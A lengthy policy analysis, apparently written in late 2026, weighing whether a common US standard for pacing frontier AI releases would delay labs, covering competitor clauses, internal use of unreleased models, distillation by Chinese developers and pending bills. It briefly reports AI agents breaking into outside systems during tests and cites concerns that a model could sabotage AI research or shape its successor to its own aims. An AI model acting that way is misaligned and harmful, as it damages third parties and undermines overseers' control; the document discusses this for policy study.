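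Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version) is looser. It says that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others follow. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) has a similar effect because its definition of a dangerous model depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That is harder to argue once a rival has released a model that can do the same.

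Anthropic once had a stronger policy that required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But the 2024 version had a footnote that allowed weaker safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

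In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to stop training models above a certain capability unless it could be sure they would be safe. The new policy allows a more flexible response, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It commits Anthropic to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports, and separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The median lead at the frontier is seven weeks, so that exception could apply much of the time.

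The labs have a serious reason for such clauses. If anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, holding back a second model with the same abilities prevents few attacks. It also costs the cautious lab money it could have spent on safety research. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

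A competitor clause can also let the developer with the weakest safeguards determine how long others spend on theirs. Suppose labs A, B and C plan to spend 40, 30 and 10 days on safeguards for equally dangerous models, and C launches first. If A and B then use their clauses, their safeguards need only be slightly better than C's, which would take each of them 11 days. This assumes that stronger safeguards always take longer and that A and B can meet any other conditions in their clauses.

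| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab follows its own policy | 40 days | 30 days | 10 days | 27 days |
| A and B use competitor clauses | 11 days | 11 days | 10 days | 11 days |
| A common standard requires 30 days | 40 days | 30 days | 30 days | 33 days |

The common standard adds an average of about 7 days of delay if the labs would otherwise have kept to their own policies, and about 23 days if they would have used the clauses that let them depart from those policies. A regulator that assumes labs would follow their published policies could therefore greatly underestimate how much its rule would slow them.

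A common standard would also remove the reason for using the clauses, as long as it covers the rival. An American law might not bind a Chinese developer that publishes an equally capable model without safeguards. But by Amodei's estimate of the gap, the Chinese model would usually come out six to twelve months after the American one. OpenAI could then argue for weaker safeguards on a model already in use or on its next one, but it could not have made that argument when it first released the model.

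There is little sign so far that these clauses have shortened delays. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, it said they sufficiently reduced the risk and did not cite its clause. Such a clause would also be hard to use properly. OpenAI, for example, would have to confirm how well a rival had protected its model, and developers keep many of those details secret.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that removing the pledge did harm in itself. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, given that it was not going to keep its promises. But he thinks people relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes later agreements harder to reach, both between labs and with governments. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

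The November delay partly supports Karnofsky. Anthropic held back a model nine months after it dropped the pledge, so a lab can evidently delay a release without having promised to. However, nobody outside the company could have predicted the delay from its policy, and rivals that would slow down only if others did can't count on Anthropic to delay again.

### How willing the labs were to wait

One can read the delays of 2026 as proof that labs will slow down without being forced. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected users in April, before the Hugging Face attack and any government restriction on releases. The six-week training delay is more than twice as long as either known government interruption, 19 days for Fable and 13 for GPT-5.6. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although rivals were launching new models.

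Labs may have good commercial reasons to be careful. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems is a bad product, and its maker may have to pay for the damage. If these risks are enough to deter labs from rushing, a common standard would add little delay, as in the two-lab example.

Labs may instead delay mainly after public embarrassment, and only briefly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes the August slowdown as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security, and says it followed a series of incidents. Apart from the April limits on Mythos, all the delays with known dates came after the July attack. OpenAI's two pauses with known lengths lasted 14 and 11 days.

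Timing alone can't show that embarrassment caused the delays, because an escape is also new evidence that a lab's safeguards don't work, and a responsible company should stop and fix them. Several of the later delays followed no public incident. Anthropic said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted its training delay, and OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra came from its own researchers. The record could also be incomplete, because a lab that spends two extra weeks on testing before it has announced a launch date doesn't have to tell anyone.

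Google did not announce a delay like OpenAI's or Anthropic's after Gemini broke into three companies in May, during a test of the model's hacking abilities, though it may have paused some work in private. It disclosed the break-ins only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. A common standard could matter most in a case like this, because it could require every lab to respond the same way to the same kind of failure.

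OpenAI may have lost less by waiting because it was short of computing power. In September the shortage led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing another popular model. This is a reason not to expect OpenAI to wait as readily when chips are plentiful, though it doesn't explain why the company paused training.

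The labs were also under outside pressure. By August they had seen the government take Fable off the market and hold back GPT-5.6, and they knew that another incident could bring stricter intervention. California's law already required them to publish safety frameworks. The summer's delays therefore show what labs do when no common standard sets release conditions but officials might still intervene. Without that threat, they might have delayed less.

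Altman thought labs should do more together, and told staff in September that OpenAI was open to a pause coordinated with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be hard to reach. He wrote publicly that pacing has a real downside and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman hoped other labs would adopt the idea, and did not think they needed to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules.

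The labs' delays mostly happened at different times, which limited their effect on the field. During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, so customers still had new models to try, although access to Argon was restricted at first.

### Whether good practices spread by themselves

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks competition can make labs less careful, but can also make them more careful through what he calls the "Race to the Top". When a lab adopts a responsible practice and shows that it works, skilled people prefer to work there, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing staff. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers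 and the media sometimes have the same effect.

There is some documentary evidence for this. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which risks to track. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic helped get OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop safety frameworks, which California and New York then wrote into law. In this case, voluntary practice came first and made a common standard easier to pass.

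Weaker terms may spread in the same way, though. Anthropic had an exception to its commitments in 2024 that applied if rivals were careless, Google and OpenAI had their own versions by April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026. The companies may have reached similar conclusions independently, but these changes show that labs with similar frameworks can all loosen them unless a binding standard prevents it.

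Amodei admits that his strategy has a drawback. A lab in the lead has more influence over its rivals, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, and he believes its record justifies the strategy.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade. In his view, Anthropic races to build superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, and this pushes other labs to join both races. That would be worthwhile if the safety standard at the "top" were high enough, but he considers it "woefully inadequate". He adds that by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example without being first, so the need for influence is a weak reason to stay in front.

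Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about the recruiting story. Candidates need to fit Anthropic's culture to get a job there, so they may praise a safety practice whether or not it affected their decision. Other companies could then overestimate how many people care about it. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. He is less sure about Anthropic's claim to have made sacrifices. In his view, it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice, for reasons that outsiders can't easily see.

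Competition for staff probably spreads some safety practices better than others. Publishing a framework or inviting outside evaluators takes relatively little from a lab, and a job candidate can easily see whether it has done so. A lab that delays a model by six weeks could lose most of its lead, and candidates can't easily tell a safety delay from a technical one. A lab that copies such a delay gives up revenue for an uncertain advantage in recruiting. If OpenAI and Google also start their next training runs six weeks late, that will be much stronger evidence for Amodei's argument than the spread of safety frameworks.

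## What a release rule leaves uncovered

A release rule applies when a developer offers a model to the public. Until then, the developer can use the model for its own work. A developer in another country may never have to comply. Capability can therefore keep rising inside the labs and abroad while customers wait longer for new models.

### How a lab gets ahead of its own releases

Suppose a lab finishes model A on day 0 and its researchers immediately start using A to write code and run experiments. This cuts the time they need to build model B from 120 days to 100. B is better at research than A, so model C takes only 85 days. The lab normally needs 30 days to prepare a launch, and a review adds 60.

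| Model | Finished in the lab | Public without a review | Public with the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
| B | Day 100 | Day 130 | Day 190 |
| C | Day 185 | Day 215 | Day 275 |

On day 185 the lab has C, but the public has only A. Without the review, the public would have B by then. The review didn't directly make B or C arrive sooner, because the researchers could have used A in either case. It might speed them up indirectly, since a lab that isn't serving A to customers has more chips free for research. But the lab earns nothing from A during the wait, which leaves less money for the next model.

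The capability gap between the lab and the public is roughly the release lag multiplied by the rate of progress. Scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen by 14 points a year, so a 90-day lag leaves the public about 3.5 points behind the lab. If AI doubled the speed of research, the same lag would leave the public 6.9 points behind, which is most of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A fixed waiting period therefore creates a larger gap as AI takes over more of the research.

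### Evidence that labs do this

Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. On 6 October, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the same model was behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had therefore used the model for serious work for weeks without a launch that a regulator could review.

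Similarly, a release rule would not limit how OpenAI used the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, or anything built from it, in its own research.

The labs have published some figures on how much of their research AI now does. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that the share Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. Staff still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

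Outside evidence is less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases and used a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

A 26% share also speeds up research less than one might expect. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74% of the time, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests a bigger effect, though AI may not be responsible for all of it.

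Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. Released models' scores don't yet clearly show such a jump. But an index of released models would show an acceleration inside the labs only after a delay, and a release rule would lengthen that delay.

### Whether it is enough to slow releases

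An opinion article in Observer argues for slowing releases but not development. It proposes that investment in chips and research continue at full speed, with independent tests before a new model becomes broadly available. It points out that drug companies routinely develop dangerous compounds in the laboratory, and the public is protected because those compounds don't reach pharmacies until they pass safety tests.

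A release rule is well suited to the danger of misuse. A criminal can't use a model that he has no access to, and a few weeks' warning gives security teams time to fix software flaws. The rule also preserves the benefits of research, and a government can enforce it without deciding how a company may use its own computers.

The drug comparison works less well for the models themselves, because a compound can't leave the laboratory by itself or help design the next one. A rule that takes effect at launch would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during an internal test, or Claude's break-ins, which also happened during tests.

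The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* focuses on the risk that people permanently lose control of AI. That risk is greatest when AI systems do most of the research on their successors, which may happen before the public has seen any of the models involved. The group worries that a model could sabotage that research or shape the next model to suit its own aims. One of its proposals is a waiting period for AI used in AI research, so customers would probably get a new model before the lab's own research teams. Outsiders could then discover the model's abilities and flaws before it helped build anything else.

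Someone who mainly fears misuse can reasonably accept a wide gap between the models labs have and the models the public can use, but that gap is alarming to anyone who mainly fears loss of control. Theft makes the gap worse for both, because someone could steal an unreleased model and misuse it. According to the AI Futures Project, US labs are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government's hackers.

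### Developers the rule can't reach

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the basic enforcement objection when GPT-4 was among the world's best models. They point out in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that a malicious developer can train a model without a licence. A government could monitor data centres for large training runs. But reaching any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, so inspectors would have to watch more and more computers, and other countries would have to do the same.

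Kapoor and Narayanan cite image recognition, where the cost of training a model to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also estimate that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 chips for two months. In their view, licensing would bring a delay of a few years at most and leave the technology with a few large companies. Thousands of products would then share the same model and its security flaws.

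A 44-fold fall in seven years means the cost halved about every 15 months. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after about eight and a half years. Falling costs are a strong argument against trying to keep everyone from getting a capability permanently. They are a much weaker argument against a rule that delays each new frontier model by a few weeks, because few companies can afford to build such a model and they are easy to find. How well such a rule works depends on how far behind the other developers are.

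| Estimate | Who is behind whom | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models behind best closed ones | 4 months | Average on its capabilities index since January 2026, published in May |
| Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk | Chinese models behind American ones | About 7 months | Average, using public release dates |
| ChinaTalk | The same | About 9 months | Adds two months for models that US labs keep in-house |
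| AI Futures Project | The same | 4–8 months | The group's judgement of the lead in raw capability |
| Amodei | The same | Rarely more than 6–12 months | His own judgement |

"Open-weight" and "Chinese" are different categories, although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, for example, while Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service. Amodei's figure is a range that he says the lead seldom exceeds, not an average.

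The same lag can also look quite different in months and in points. Epoch AI equates its four months with a gap of 8 points, but at the trend of 14 points a year, 8 points takes almost seven months. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5. Such mismatches arise partly because a lag in months depends on when an earlier model happened to pass a particular score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), for example, takes the score of a new open model, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases. On a different index from Epoch's, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June and was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60.

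The lag also varies with the type of test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models were about seven months behind at judging furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month figure, the lag would be nearly eight months.

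### The argument that a US rule gives away the lead

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because, in his words, "whoever wins AI wins". *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks as saying that the US is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts".

The argument is that an American rule binds only American labs, so a six-month delay cuts their lead over Chinese labs by six months. Once a Chinese lab catches up, customers and governments around the world can get the most capable model from a developer that never had to pass the tests. China's registration rule would probably not stop the lab from publishing the weights. The dangerous capability then arrives about when it would have without the rule, but from a less careful developer, and the US has less influence over what happens next.

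The AI Futures Project accepts that the US lead over China limits how long the US can slow down alone, but thinks the limit is looser than it looks because Chinese developers get much of their progress from American ones. The lead is only four to eight months, but the group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US labs stopped improving their models. The US could also speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

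The main mechanism is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves a great deal of computing power. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American labs now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, and that a rival can copy the resulting skills from the finished model. It also describes a study in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model.

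Some Chinese labs do this on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. US officials have accused Moonshot, a Beijing company, of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Claude Fable 5, according to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to changes in the model's design.

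There are other ways to benefit from being second. A follower can buy training data and practice environments a few months later for a fraction of the price, read about methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk reports an IFP estimate that the leading US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, enough for a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, though he starts from a lag of only three to six months.

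If US labs hold each model for an extra six months, Chinese labs wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the balance between them may hardly change. The US labs can still use those models internally during the delay, and ChinaTalk suggests that release delays might even widen the true gap for this reason.

The conclusion is plausible, but Chinese labs wouldn't slow down immediately. A developer that is seven months behind still has seven months' worth of better models on the market to copy. The slowdown would be greatest as it drew close to the best model. Blocking distillation also conflicts with slowing US development, though the two policies often appear together. If American labs succeed in blocking distillation, their lead should grow, but Chinese developers would depend less on American models and so would slow down less when the US did.

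### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

In late November, Reuters published the first detailed reports of Chinese labs falling behind schedule. The story relies on anonymous sources and appears in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said that better protection against distillation had partly delayed it, and that new American chip rules could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would arrive in January 2027 on that schedule. One source instead expected K4 around the middle of 2027, and said the gap between releases could grow to 12 months or more if Moonshot lost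 all its access to computing power abroad.

The chip rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI" stands for superintelligence, a term the US government now often uses for AI.)

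Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation and cutting off chips affect different stages of training. Blocking distillation mostly slows updates to existing models, because copied answers are useful in the later rounds. Cutting off chips affects the first and largest round, which a new flagship needs. Z.ai's recent releases fit this explanation only partly. The protection against distillation reportedly delayed its flagship, but the company still released an update, GLM-5.4, in the same week as the Reuters story.

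These reports support one part of the AI Futures Project's argument. If Z.ai's flagship is late because the company can't copy enough from American models, it was relying on them. The chip rule does not support the argument, because it shows that the US can slow its rivals directly, whether or not American labs slow down. American labs also did not stop releasing better models in November, so nobody has yet seen how Chinese developers would respond if they did.

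As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's instead, one source told Reuters. If only one or two American labs delayed their releases, Moonshot would still have other strong models to learn from, but it wouldn't if all of them did. A common rule should therefore slow Chinese developers more than the same delay by a single lab.

It is unclear how long the effect will last. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. A lab can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still need to see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Chinese developers are also working with Huawei to replace American chips. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. NDTV's *Trump Has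 Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Beijing could also retaliate against further measures by restricting rare earths.

### How much delay a lead allows

Call the US lead L, in months, and suppose that US labs stop improving their models. A follower that needs no help from them closes the gap by one month every month. If it depends on them, it continues at only a fraction a of its usual speed. The US may also want to keep some reserve r, so that it never falls level. The longest common delay it can afford is then:

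**allowed delay = (L − r) / a**

The formula also works if US labs slow down instead of stopping, provided the follower's borrowed progress slows in proportion. The same total delay then builds up over a longer period. The AI Futures Project's estimates imply that *a* is about 0.5, since China would need a year to close a lead of roughly six months. The table assumes no reserve.

| US lead | Follower keeps its speed (a = 1) | Follower slows to half speed (a = 0.5) |
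|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |

With a seven-month lead, the US could delay by four months and still be three months ahead if the follower kept its speed, or by eight months if the follower slowed to half speed.

An ordinary pre-release review fits easily within these limits. A review that adds 30 days to every launch uses up at most one month of the lead in total, and may use up none of the lead in capability if the labs continue their research while they wait. A growing queue for review would use up more with each release, and a limit on research could use up far more. The common limit in Gan's model added 51 months, more than any lead in the table would allow, even with a follower at half speed.

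Open-weight models limit how long delaying a release can help prevent misuse. If they are four months behind and keep advancing at the same pace, a lab that holds back a model for four months will release it at about the time anyone can download an equally capable one. The delay still gives security teams four months to prepare, but a longer one would add little protection. Slower US releases would extend this period only if open-weight developers slowed down too.

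The least certain number in the formula is the reserve. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, and wants that lead to be as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that fear of China rests more on impressions, such as the size of its ambitions or a few famous successes, than on measured capability. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models to be months behind, yet people keep describing China as about to catch up. If the reserve officials want grows as fast as the lead, the allowed delay will stay at zero.

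## Proposals for one US standard and the delay each would build in

Most American proposals for a common standard would use up little of the US lead over China. The leading House bill relies on audits, which don't delay releases. The plans with the longest delays have not yet become bills. Congress had passed none of the proposals by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who it covers, and when | Time it builds in | Who can block a model, and why | Internal use |
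|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing proposal (June) | Models above a computing threshold | No limit given for tests | The government, for unacceptable risk in four areas | Blocking power concerns deployment |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Labs that take part, before a release | Up to 30 days | Nobody at first | Testing is tied to release |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | No set wait before launch | The government, if a model is dangerous | Unclear |
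| White House accord (September) | Six companies, at all times | None | Nobody | Companies monitor their own models |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Frontier developers, at intervals | None | A federal judge, for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Probably, since a judge could block use |
| American AI Security Act (November) | Models awaiting release | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | The government, until its deadline passes | Review comes before launch |
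| Amodei's five principles (November) | Developers at or near the frontier, before training, internal use and release | 60–90 days before a model helps build the next one | Authorities, for unacceptable risk or inadequate safeguards | Yes |
| OpenAI's capability limits (November) | Labs that agree, before each threshold | Until safeguards are good enough | Nobody named | Yes, because the limits apply to development |
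| AI Futures Project's options | US frontier companies, at all times | For example, nine months before a model helps with AI research | The government, through limits on computing power, model age or risk | Yes, it is the main target |

The last three proposals aim to slow development. Anthropic's testing proposal, Hassabis's standards body and the American AI Security Act aim to catch dangerous models, with some delay as a by-product. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act promise developers clear rules. These could speed up releases if they replaced unpredictable government interventions.

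Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But Trump still opposes broad restrictions on AI development, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

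### Bills and promises that rely on audits

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits by independent organisations under the Commerce Department's oversight, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the largest labs would have been audited twice a year. A lab that releases a model every two months would therefore launch about three models between audits.

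The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year to write voluntary standards and evaluate models, but the center would not have had to clear models for release, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Developers would therefore not have had to queue for approval.

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the drafters split it into 11 bills, and that by mid-September the ones before the House Science Committee had cleared that committee but not reached the House floor. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and is before a different committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December, but in late November Trahan was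 still reworking how the bill treats state laws.

The FRONTIER Act would license competing private organisations to check developers' work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, says the Act would hold developers and checkers to one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", without writing a particular test into law. The government could revoke the licence of a checker whose work proved unreliable. Several checkers could handle more models than one government office, but a developer might look for the most lenient one.

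The bill would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Fathom wants lawmakers to add ways to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, so that the government doesn't have to wait until a catastrophe is imminent. This might reduce the worst delays, because a lab can fix a problem during development while other work continues, whereas a halt close to launch leaves a finished model idle.

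Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A uniform national standard would save companies some paperwork but probably little time before launch, because the state laws it would replace don't require developers to wait before releasing a model. It would save more time if it prevented another improvised intervention like those of June 2026, but to do that, the law would have to stop agencies from using other powers, such as export controls, in place of the new procedure.

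Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, deals only with disclosure. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous discoveries to the Commerce Department, including evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI without human help, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reporting would not stop a company from using or releasing the model. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks.

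The White House accord of 29 September doesn't make companies wait either. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, analyses a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is very probably the same document. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Cato lists the same three elements, plus an internal team to carry out the controls.

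Each company chooses its own auditor, who doesn't need a government licence. Cato likes this flexibility and thinks the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks its public promises. But a new lab that hasn't signed has made no such promises. It's also unclear whether a company that passes its audit could still lose a model to export controls, as Anthropic did with Fable, so a signatory can't treat a good audit as permission to launch.

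### Two models for testing before release

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party, either a government agency or an authorised private organisation, would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

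Until then, Anthropic had supported only disclosure laws, because it thought rules written too early would create pointless work and miss the real dangers. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to test for. His essay sets no limit on how long the tests may take, so nobody can estimate the delay from it.

In the same essay, he warns that AI could produce so many new drugs that it overloads the medicines agencies, which typically take seven to eight years per drug, and he asks them to prepare faster methods. An AI testing agency could also be overloaded if AI speeds up the development of models.

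In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by the industry and overseen by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Hassabis's plan, labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this gradual start with Amodei's plan for a federal agency that could block models from the outset.

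Lawfare traces the idea to a proposal one of its contributors made in April. Google adopted the structure in June under the name "FARO". Hassabis told Axios that the other leading labs agreed with his plan in broad terms and that his talks with the administration had been "very positive". He wanted the body to open before the end of the year. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that, three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The September accord did not create such a body.

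Hassabis's proposal allows up to 30 days for review, the same maximum as in Trump's June executive order. An industry-funded body could presumably avoid the federal salary limits that make it hard for CAISI to hire testers. But a lab in a hurry could skip the review until sharing became compulsory.

### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, is much narrower than Amodei's June essay. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill leaves out automated research, the fourth danger on Amodei's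 June list.

Independent evaluators would examine each lab and its models periodically. If they found such a risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but no agency could suspend it without a judge. An ordinary launch would not have to wait for any of these steps.

The draft might have prevented some of the delays of June 2026. If its ban on other agency action also covered export controls, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that the jailbreak created an imminent danger before it took Fable from American customers. The ban would not have applied to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI complied with a request rather than an order.

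Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

Six weeks later, Amodei asked for much more. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details of the five principles in his November essay:

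- Developers must assess risks before they start training a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and must publicly disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed third party must test models and audit developers. Authorities can block a release, and also training or use inside the company.
- Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
- A significantly more capable model can't help improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
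- Authorities can block training or deployment when a model reaches a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth principle could cause the longest delay because it has no time limit. If a lab needed eight months to secure its computers well enough, it would have to wait that long.

The essay also differs from the October draft in how it treats state laws. Amodei now wants federal law to mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even when they follow the rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. Launch dates would be harder to predict than under one national standard, because a state could add its own waiting period. Liability would also give companies a financial reason to keep testing after they had met the legal minimum.

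### Waiting periods for AI used in AI research

The 60-to-90-day wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people. It gives human researchers time to study a new model before that model influences the next one. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to models that advance the state of the art. During that wait, staff can still use the model for safety and security research if the company has found it safe to use internally.

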